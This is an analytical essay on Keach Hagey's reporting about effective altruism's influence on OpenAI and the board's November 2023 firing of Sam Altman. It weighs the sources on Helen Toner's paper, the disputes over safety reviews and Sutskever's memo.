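# Keach Hagey on Effective Altruism and OpenAI's Safety Faction

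## How Hagey traces effective altruism to OpenAI's board

Keach Hagey is a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* who covers technology and media companies. She wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back five days later. Two of the four directors who voted him out had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing human extinction. People have argued ever since about how much the directors' ties to the movement explain the firing.

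Hagey's account of Altman's firing starts decades earlier, with people who had never heard of him. It is more complicated than the notes to Hagey's interview on the podcast Keen On America, which lean towards describing the firing as a clash between a safety faction and those who favoured acceleration. The safety faction was never a formal group. The term refers to the people at OpenAI and on its board who put caution about advanced AI first. Acceleration is the view that companies should develop and release AI quickly because its benefits outweigh the risks of speed.

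### The company, the five days and the sources

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2023 the nonprofit still controlled the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT, even though Microsoft had invested $10 billion in that company in January. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described this arrangement shortly after the firing. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission, which was to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) for the benefit of humanity. They had no comparable duty to investors. Under the bylaws, a majority of them could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

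The events ran as follows:

- 17 November: The board fires Altman on a video call and announces that he was "not consistently candid in his communications". It also takes the chairmanship from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigns within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
- 18 November: Investors and executives press for Altman's return, and the board opens talks.
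- 19 November: The talks fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive.
- 20 November: Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threaten to leave, among them Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the firing three days earlier.
- 21–22 November: The two sides reach a deal. Altman returns, and only one of the directors who fired him, Adam D'Angelo, keeps a seat.

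OpenAI's employees later called these days "the Blip".

Hagey first wrote about them that same month in the *Journal*, with Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin. She already knew the subject because the book grew out of a profile of Altman from the spring of 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. In March 2025 the *Journal* ran an excerpt from the book titled *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. *Wired* ran a second excerpt, on the older history, in May, and the book came out on May 20. According to PrometheusRoot's web page *The Optimist*, the book draws on more than 250 interviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a published account of the March excerpt, describes the excerpt as based on insiders' testimony. Insiders have sides to defend, which is a bigger problem for the boardroom scenes than for the early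 history, where public documents can often settle disputes.

Robert McMillan and Seetharaman, not Hagey, wrote "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley", the *Journal* article that put effective altruism at the centre of the affair. Gwern, an independent writer who keeps a long bibliography of the episode, lists it separately from the piece by Hagey and her colleagues.

### From the Extropians to DeepMind

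*The Optimist* opens at a dinner shortly before Altman's firing, where the investor Peter Thiel warns him about the effective altruists in his company. Thiel himself had helped fund the ideas he was complaining about.

Hagey's account begins with the Extropians, a loose movement of the late 1980s and 1990s whose members hoped technology would free people from ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, came out of that movement and founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute's original purpose was to hasten the singularity, the point at which a machine smarter than its makers starts to improve itself and progress moves beyond human understanding.

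Yudkowsky's early optimism had rested on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and act on it. He later came to think that nothing guarantees this. A machine can be extremely good at reaching any goal, and if its makers specify the goal badly, greater intelligence only makes the result worse. So the institute turned from hastening superintelligence to what Yudkowsky called "friendly AI", the problem of building a machine whose aims are compatible with human survival. New Statesman (2025), in a scathing review of his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also treats this reversal as the main fact of his career.

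The rationalists were a community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. They set out to reason more accurately, and they took existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) seriously. Both interests came from Yudkowsky, who thought people dismissed the danger from AI because they reasoned badly, and who hoped that better reasoners would see it.

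Thiel gave the institute early funding, a fact the New Statesman repeats, and paid for the Singularity Summit, the annual conference that Yudkowsky's circle ran. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind, met Thiel there and won his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. Hagey puts the investment at $2.25 million. She writes in her *Wired* excerpt, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, that Yudkowsky helped bring DeepMind and Thiel together and that his ideas had already inspired one of the company's founders.

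The links Hagey draws are well supported up to this point. A donation, a conference and an investment all leave records, and people with no stake in her book had described them before she did. These events show that a man who feared superintelligence helped one of the first companies that set out to build it find funding, an irony that Hagey uses well.

The next step, from DeepMind to OpenAI, relies much more on people's memories of conversations. Hagey reports that Thiel and Altman talked about DeepMind's progress, and that these talks contributed to the idea for OpenAI. She also points to a short blog post from February 2014 in which Altman named AI as a trend that people were probably ignoring. The post is weak evidence for Thiel's influence, because Google had bought DeepMind a few weeks earlier and anyone who followed technology had reason to be thinking about AI. Altman also didn't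 warn about AI in that post. His essays calling superhuman machine intelligence a threat to human existence came a year later, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the argument to a far wider audience.

The best evidence of Yudkowsky's influence comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The statement carries a lot of weight because Altman was a founder describing his own motives. But he was also teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted the whole enterprise stopped, and he had good reason to enjoy giving Yudkowsky credit for it.

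The evidence is thinner for other members of the founding group. An unsigned chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, on Pedro Doria's website, describes Brockman as drawn to the rationalist community around LessWrong before he left the payments company Stripe. Even if this is accurate, reading LessWrong shows which arguments a person had met, not whether he accepted them. A great many programmers in San Francisco read the site in those years, and plenty of them went on to build AI as fast as they could. The *Wired* headline's claim that one relationship "launched the AI revolution" goes well beyond this evidence.

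### "Altruists" and the Open Philanthropy grant

Effective altruism and Yudkowsky's Rationalist community overlap but have separate origins. LittleSis describes his community as people "who called themselves Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists", as though one group had changed its name. Effective altruism grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the very poor, and its first organisations mostly worked on poverty. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky helped to found in 2007, ranked charities by how much good they did per dollar. Giving What We Can, which began in Oxford in 2009, asked members to pledge a tenth of their income.

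The idea of expected value led part of the movement from malaria nets to AI. It compares projects by multiplying how good an outcome would be by the probability of bringing it about. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. If future people count too, the figure becomes so large that almost any project to prevent extinction beats almost any project to reduce poverty. Critics answer that the one in a million is usually a guess, and that multiplying it by an enormous number gives a larger number that is still a guess. Those who accepted the arithmetic found that the rationalists had already been working for years on AI, the most alarming extinction risk.

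According to the unsigned summary, Hagey tells this history in a chapter called "Altruists" and ends it with a grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder linked to effective altruism. Under the terms of the grant, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, posted the same terms.

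OpenAI had other funders, and Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. In its view, only a few organisations were both at the front of AI research and openly trying to build AI that would transform society, and OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It thought a funder close to one of them could encourage safety research from the inside, give the subject some standing among AI researchers, and be involved if the technology arrived early. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), study of the policy problems ahead, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by its expected value, saying it was willing "to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

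The page also shows how close the two organisations already were. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy therefore did not infiltrate OpenAI, although the personal ties meant the transaction was not at arm's length.

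It is harder to say whether the alliance changed OpenAI. The summary of "Altruists" presents the grant as the moment when a philosophy of caution entered the company, after which OpenAI began to hedge on its founding promise to share its research openly. But that shift was under way before Karnofsky took his seat. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secure, but that OpenAI had since published material closer to the funder's own view. Influence could still have come earlier, through the shared house or the researchers themselves. One of the three sources listed on the grant page is "Should AI Be Open?", an essay critical of OpenAI's plan from Slate Star Codex, the blog of the rationalist writer Scott Alexander. So somebody at the funder had read the rationalists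 on this question, but there is no comparable evidence for anyone at OpenAI.

The grant's three years ended in 2020, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, joined that same year, according to Fortune (2024). She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, which provided continuity in outlook and personal connections. But the published terms of the grant mention no right to name a successor, and by November 2023 Open Philanthropy had no representative on the board.

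### Six directors, and how to count them

The board shrank from nine directors to six in 2023, before the crisis. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left early in the year. Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, resigned in March, and the former congressman Will Hurd resigned in July, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Documented ties to effective altruism |
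|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No institutional tie |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | No institutional tie |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No institutional tie; shares the worry about extinction |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Worked with Moskovitz at Facebook; sits on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company |
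| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Worked at Open Philanthropy, which also gave CSET its founding grant |
| Tasha McCauley | Robotics engineer and scientist at the RAND Corporation | Served as a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism |

Hagey counts two directors with ties to effective altruism, Toner and McCauley. She bases this on jobs, grants and trusteeships. In the week of the firing, the news site Semafor counted three, including D'Angelo. It also described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to the movement.

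In *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence linking D'Angelo, the third person Semafor named, to effective altruism. Semafor reported that D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz, sat on Asana's board and voiced similar concerns about AI, though it gave no examples of those concerns. D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*, before effective altruism had a name. Lovely asked several long-standing members of the movement, and none of them considered D'Angelo an effective altruist. Lovely also searched the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Counting mentions is a crude test, and members of a movement under attack have a motive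 to disown people. Still, the two checks agree, and Semafor's strongest evidence was D'Angelo's connection to Moskovitz.

Lovely criticizes the opposite error just as strongly. Before the firing, OpenAI had stated that none of its directors were effective altruists, which is hard to believe of Toner and McCauley unless the term covers only people who apply it to themselves. On Sutskever, Lovely points out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines. If fearing extinction were enough to make someone an effective altruist, the label would no longer identify people in the movement. The evidence supports Hagey's count of two effective altruists on the board.

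Effective altruism alone does not fully explain Altman's removal. The movement gained no board seats in 2023; its share rose because other people left. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) faults Altman for letting three allies go without replacing them. Removing Altman still took four of the board's six votes. Toner and McCauley cast two, and the others came from D'Angelo, who ran his own technology company, and Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and worked with Altman for eight years.

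## Helen Toner's paper and Altman's effort to remove her

In October 2023, a month before Toner voted to fire Altman, her employer, CSET, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper praised one of OpenAI's competitors. Altman told her that she had harmed the company, and he then tried to remove her from the board. People close to the directors later said his conduct in that effort was one of the reasons the board fired him.

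### Costly signals

Most of the paper is about governments. It examines how a state or a company can convince others that it means what it says about AI, when promises are easy to make and rivals have reason to bluff. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. One example is a chief executive who publicly guarantees the privacy of customers' data. If the company breaks the promise, customers may leave and the board may discipline the chief executive, so outsiders have more reason to believe a public guarantee than a private one.

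The authors describe four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and loses face if it backs out.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start, for example by building a facility for testing AI.
- **Installment costs:** the sender pays later, for example by keeping up checks on its AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but can recover some of the money over time, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

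They apply the idea to military AI, to the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and to companies' releases of large language models. The last case study covers OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

The OpenAI example in Toner's paper is the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks that the company published with the model. Researchers liked it, but the paper argued that it did little to persuade anyone else of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", built on a model its customers were already using, and had not published safety testing in the same detail. ChatGPT's success then pushed competitors to speed up or get round their own safety reviews, and Google created a fast track for releases. According to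 the paper, this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. The paper also listed other people's complaints about OpenAI, over copyright, the working conditions of the people who label its data, and how easily users could bypass its safety controls.

The authors judged Anthropic more favorably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product, and they classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They wrote that by waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

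OpenAI is one of two company examples in one of the paper's three case studies. CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* names no company. Gwern called the passage on OpenAI "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read", in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted on his blog during the week of the firing. That is about right on the paper's length and readership, but it is a poor guide to how the passage would read inside OpenAI. A serving director had put her name to a comparison that mildly criticised the company, favouring its closest rival and blaming its best-known product for other companies' haste.

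### Altman's complaint and Toner's reply

In an email to colleagues seen by *The New York Times*, Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company's use of data. He added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis, and Altman complained that they did not agree about the damage.

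The *Journal* reported in November 2023 that Toner told the board she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Some OpenAI executives replied that everything about the company ends up in the press.

How reasonable Altman's complaint was depends on how one sees the job of an OpenAI director. At an ordinary company, a director who publicly rates a competitor's conduct above her own company's during a federal investigation should expect an angry call. But OpenAI's mission gave Toner some reason to discuss publicly whether the company's releases were making the whole industry less careful. She apologized for the wording, which suggests she thought the complaint had some merit, but she did not withdraw the analysis.

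Sutskever agreed with Altman about the paper. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He remembered that the article praised Anthropic, and thought it a strange thing for Toner to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed her removal with Altman and, "at least at one point", had supported it. Sutskever himself worried about extinction, so the quarrel over the paper did not divide the safety faction from those who favoured acceleration.

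### What Altman said about McCauley

Removing Toner would also have taken four votes. Altman and Brockman had two, and Sutskever would have made three. The fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley.

Removing Toner would have changed who controlled OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of the five remaining directors, a majority that could fill the empty seats. Gwern made this argument in the comment that Willison reposted, and added that the directors had failed to agree on new members because both sides knew the appointments could decide the majority. The arithmetic is right as long as Sutskever stayed with Altman. It shows what Altman stood to gain, but not that he wanted Toner out for that reason, since he had also given a reason unrelated to board seats.

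Reporters gradually worked out what he did next:

- **The *New Yorker*, December 2023:** Charles Duhigg reported that Altman approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's perspective said he acknowledged having been "ham-fisted" in how he tried to remove a director, but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board.
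- ***Time*, December 2023:** Two people familiar with the discussions said that Altman told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately, and that this was untrue.
- **Hagey, March 2025:** In her *Journal* excerpt, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the article. McCauley had said no such thing.

An earlier leak had named McCauley as the director Altman misquoted, and Gwern had presumed that the listener was D'Angelo. Hagey's reporting corrected that guess. According to Mowshowitz, Hagey also called the misquotation the most egregious of Altman's lies. If so, she presented it as an established fact rather than one side's allegation.

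The accounts are consistent, but they may come from fewer witnesses than there are articles. Only Altman and Sutskever took part in the conversation, and only McCauley could say for certain that she had never expressed the view. Sutskever and McCauley both voted to fire Altman, and the anonymous people "familiar with the board's discussions" could easily be the same few people talking to several reporters. When Musk's lawyer showed Sutskever Hagey's article during the deposition, Sutskever said he was not familiar with it. That doesn't rule him out as one of her sources, since people often don't read the articles they help with.

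The person on Altman's side who spoke to the *New Yorker* accepted that Altman had tried to remove a director and had done it badly, and disputed only the claim that he had deceived anyone. It could have been an honest misunderstanding, for instance if McCauley had complained about the paper and Altman thought she meant more than she did. The *New Yorker*'s wording, that directors "felt" misrepresented, is compatible with this, but the accounts in *Time* and by Hagey are much less so. Their version is probably right, given that the directors caught the discrepancy by comparing notes at the time, but it still relies on the word of people who had fallen out with Altman.

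### How much the episode counted in the firing

In the week of the firing, the quarrel over the paper seemed to many people to explain it. Futurism, summarising the *New York Times* report, said that the quarrel seemed to have been the main catalyst. A few weeks later, *Time*'s sources said that the episode did not spur the decision, but was one of several incidents that convinced the four directors that they could not supervise OpenAI if they could not trust Altman.

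Toner's own statements are close to *Time*'s version. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, she told the *Journal* in December 2023 that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, though she declined to discuss particular incidents. She had also written on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". On a podcast in May 2024, she said more bluntly that after the paper came out, Altman had started lying to other directors to push her off the board.

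Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, and the jury heard from both Toner and McCauley (Fortune, 2026). In a recorded deposition, described in The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner said the process that led to Altman's firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. She said the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not any one action.

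Toner has an obvious interest in this version, since she would look vindictive if she had voted to fire Altman for trying to remove her rather than because of a long record of complaints. But her account has stayed much the same since 2023, and Sutskever, whose own board seat was not at risk in the quarrel over the paper, had been gathering complaints of a different kind.

### "A bunch of effective altruists"

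On 15 November, two days before the firing, OpenAI executives discussed the company's image in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. The *Journal* reported in 2023 that leaders and employees had become increasingly worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", as one of them put it. A senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the *Journal* took to mean putting more distance between the company and the movement.

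The timing explains some of this. Earlier that month a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the world's most famous effective altruist, of fraud. The *Journal* reported that some of the fears at OpenAI centred on Toner because she had worked at Open Philanthropy. This suggests that her ties to the movement worried the executives mainly as a risk to OpenAI's reputation, a concern they could have had without holding any view on how fast to build AI.

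Toner's ties could also make her praise of Anthropic look partisan. OpenAI's lawyer pursued this at Sutskever's deposition. Just before turning to the paper, she asked him about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, its connection to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. The lawyer's questions aren't evidence of what executives thought in 2023, and Sutskever had disliked the paper even though, he said, he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

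Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that effective altruism had nothing to do with why the directors fired Altman and mattered only because it gave Altman a motive for trying to remove directors. He suggests that warnings like the one Thiel gave over dinner had made Altman and his allies paranoid. That may be true of Altman's general outlook, but he had already confronted Toner before that dinner. According to the *New York Times*, his email about the paper was about criticism and the regulator. Nothing the *Journal* quoted from the Slack channel was a proposal to remove her.

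### Gwern's inference about Sutskever

Gwern supplied that missing step in late November 2023. People were asking why Sutskever had turned on Altman, and some thought Q*, a rumoured research breakthrough, had frightened him. Gwern argued that Sutskever had seen the Slack exchange. On this theory, Altman had told the board that he objected to Toner's paper, but the executives' messages showed that the real objection was to her ties to effective altruism. The messages would have given Sutskever written proof that Altman had not been candid. The dates also seemed to fit. If Sutskever changed sides on 15 November, the board fired Altman about as quickly as it could arrange the meetings.

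It was a clever reading of the little that was public, and it explained both the haste and the board's phrase about candour. But even then it relied on a weak assumption. The messages the *Journal* described show executives worrying about their image, and they contradict Altman only if we assume the executives were discussing his reasons for removing Toner. Gwern admitted that the wider conversation was missing.

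The later evidence fits the theory much less well. In Hagey's 2025 account, Sutskever began looking to replace Altman after Altman had promised both him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. The confusion wasted months of work. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes this more mildly, as a year of thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership. People can misremember a grievance as older than it was, especially when testifying in court. But Sutskever also held a series of discussions with the other three directors and then, at their request, wrote and sent them a 52-page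 memo, which he could hardly have done in two days.

Sutskever's support for removing Toner is odd, because he had been thinking for a year about removing Altman. He may have distrusted Altman and still thought that Toner had behaved badly. Or he may have believed at the time that McCauley already agreed. Either way, Gwern was wrong to assume that Sutskever was on Altman's side until mid-November.

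The exchange might still have been the last straw, and Gwern retreated to roughly that position after *Time*'s article came out, but none of the directors has given the exchange as a reason. Gwern was right, though, that screenshots played a large part in what Sutskever did. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati.

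## Why the board fired Altman, in Hagey's account

Hagey presents the firing as the result of complaints that built up over about a year, most of them about things Altman had said or left unsaid. Two published summaries of her March 2025 excerpt, by Mowshowitz and in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, largely agree on what the complaints were. Some were about whether OpenAI and Microsoft had properly checked a model for safety before releasing it. Others were about Altman's candour, whether the directors could supervise him, and who would choose new directors.

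### The empty seats

After Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023, the six remaining directors could not agree on replacements. A news report in Gwern's bibliography describes months of disagreement. This deadlock could have happened without anyone being dishonest.

The vacancies also gave Sutskever his chance. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer reads him a line from Hagey's excerpt that describes him as waiting until "the board dynamics would allow for Altman to be replaced", and he confirms it. He had wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures produced one. Before that, he said, removing Altman had not seemed feasible enough to plan for. The departures help explain why the board could act in 2023, but not why it acted that November.

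### Disputes over safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review major releases before deployment. In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, describes how one director, McCauley, found out. An employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it.

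The test may not have been dangerous. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in 2026 that the model posed no major risk. She objected that a company needs safety procedures it can rely on people to follow. Mowshowitz considers the test more serious because it involved Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He infers that Sydney's behaviour may have permanently affected later models by entering their training data. He also writes that Altman "allowed" the test, but the *New Yorker* passage he later quoted faults Altman only for keeping quiet about it.

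Sutskever's file also included a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. In Hagey's account, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need to go to the joint safety board. Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, denied having said so. Murati repeated the accusation under oath in a video deposition, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever could not independently confirm the story, which he had heard from Murati, and he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

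At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman answered the accusations of dishonesty in general terms. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Any one of these disputes could have come from an honest mistake. He might have thought an approval was on its way, forgotten about India or misunderstood a lawyer. It is harder to believe that all of them were honest mistakes, because each one made OpenAI look more careful about its reviews than it was. But the people who collected these examples were looking for deceptions, and had no reason to record mistakes that made OpenAI look less careful.

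### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. The company expected little from the release, which makes the omission easier to understand.

The directors also had a more ordinary complaint, about the OpenAI Startup Fund. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would see none of its profits. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Even if all of that was true, the directors could still object, because they could not police conflicts of interest they did not know about.

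Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised a similar point at the trial. In 2023 Altman had told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest he held through another company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman testified he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

### Murati's complaints and Sutskever's file

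Murati complained to the board about how Altman managed people. Brockman reported to her but went directly to Altman when he disagreed with her. Hagey writes that after Murati raised her concerns, Altman brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If Hagey has the sequence right, this cut the directors off from one of their best sources of information, though there can be good reasons to include human resources in a dispute.

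Murati's later testimony is consistent with this account. She was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). When Molo listed her among the witnesses who said Altman had deceived them, Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree.

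Sutskever collected dozens of examples like these. On the first page of his memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

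Sutskever's deposition showed how little he had checked the memo's claims. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. The memo named people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had contacted them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people involved himself, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

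The memo also faulted Altman for failing to take a position when Dario Amodei, before leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected those conditions outright. The complaint that Altman was too evasive with one of the best-known advocates of AI safety fits badly with the idea that Sutskever was acting for a safety faction.

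### Whether the complaints were about safety

The table sorts the complaints by subject and includes Altman's effort to remove Toner.

| Complaint | Who raised it | Safety | Candour | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock over new directors | Directors on both sides | No | No | Yes |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Toner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's test in India | An employee, to McCauley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
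| GPT-4 Turbo's review | Murati, through Sutskever | Yes | Yes | No |
| No notice of ChatGPT | Directors | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | Directors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment of Murati | Murati | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting promises about research | Sutskever | No | Yes | No |
| Misquoting McCauley about Toner | Directors comparing notes | No | Yes | Yes |

Candour appears in almost every row, which supports the board's original statement, but safety also played a part in the firing. If Altman had told the directors plainly that the joint safety board had approved only one of the three enhancements, they might have argued with him about the other two, but they would have had no reason to distrust him. They would hardly have fired him for misleading them about something trivial. The false statement was serious because it concerned safety checks, at a company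 whose directors were supposed to put safety ahead of profit and had few other ways to find out what was going on. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

The best evidence against a safety motive comes from WilmerHale, the law firm that a committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023 to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it concluded that the old board fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted without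 a full inquiry and had given Altman no chance to respond, which fits Sutskever's testimony.

OpenAI had already taken Altman back when it published this summary, and Farrow and Marantz found that WilmerHale never released a written report. Altman told them he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Still, the summary is more credible where it was awkward for the company, and OpenAI had little to gain from confirming the old board's reasons for firing him. The finding about safety suited OpenAI better, but Toner had said much the same in 2023. That finding is also consistent with the complaints about the joint safety board, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety reviews without believing that any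 particular product is dangerous.

Farrow and Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people, give safety a more central role. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* quotes their statement that Sutskever compiled his memos after he "grew more distressed about A.I. safety". They found no single decisive offence. In a WNYC Studios interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that Altman's behaviour gradually convinced people like Sutskever that he could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their report that some directors took the memos to mean that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". Their account agrees with Hagey's about what Altman did, and explains more fully why the directors thought it mattered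 so much.

The trial did not settle why the board fired Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI in under two hours, after the defence argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Altman never conceded that the board had fired him for lying.

### The four directors' motives

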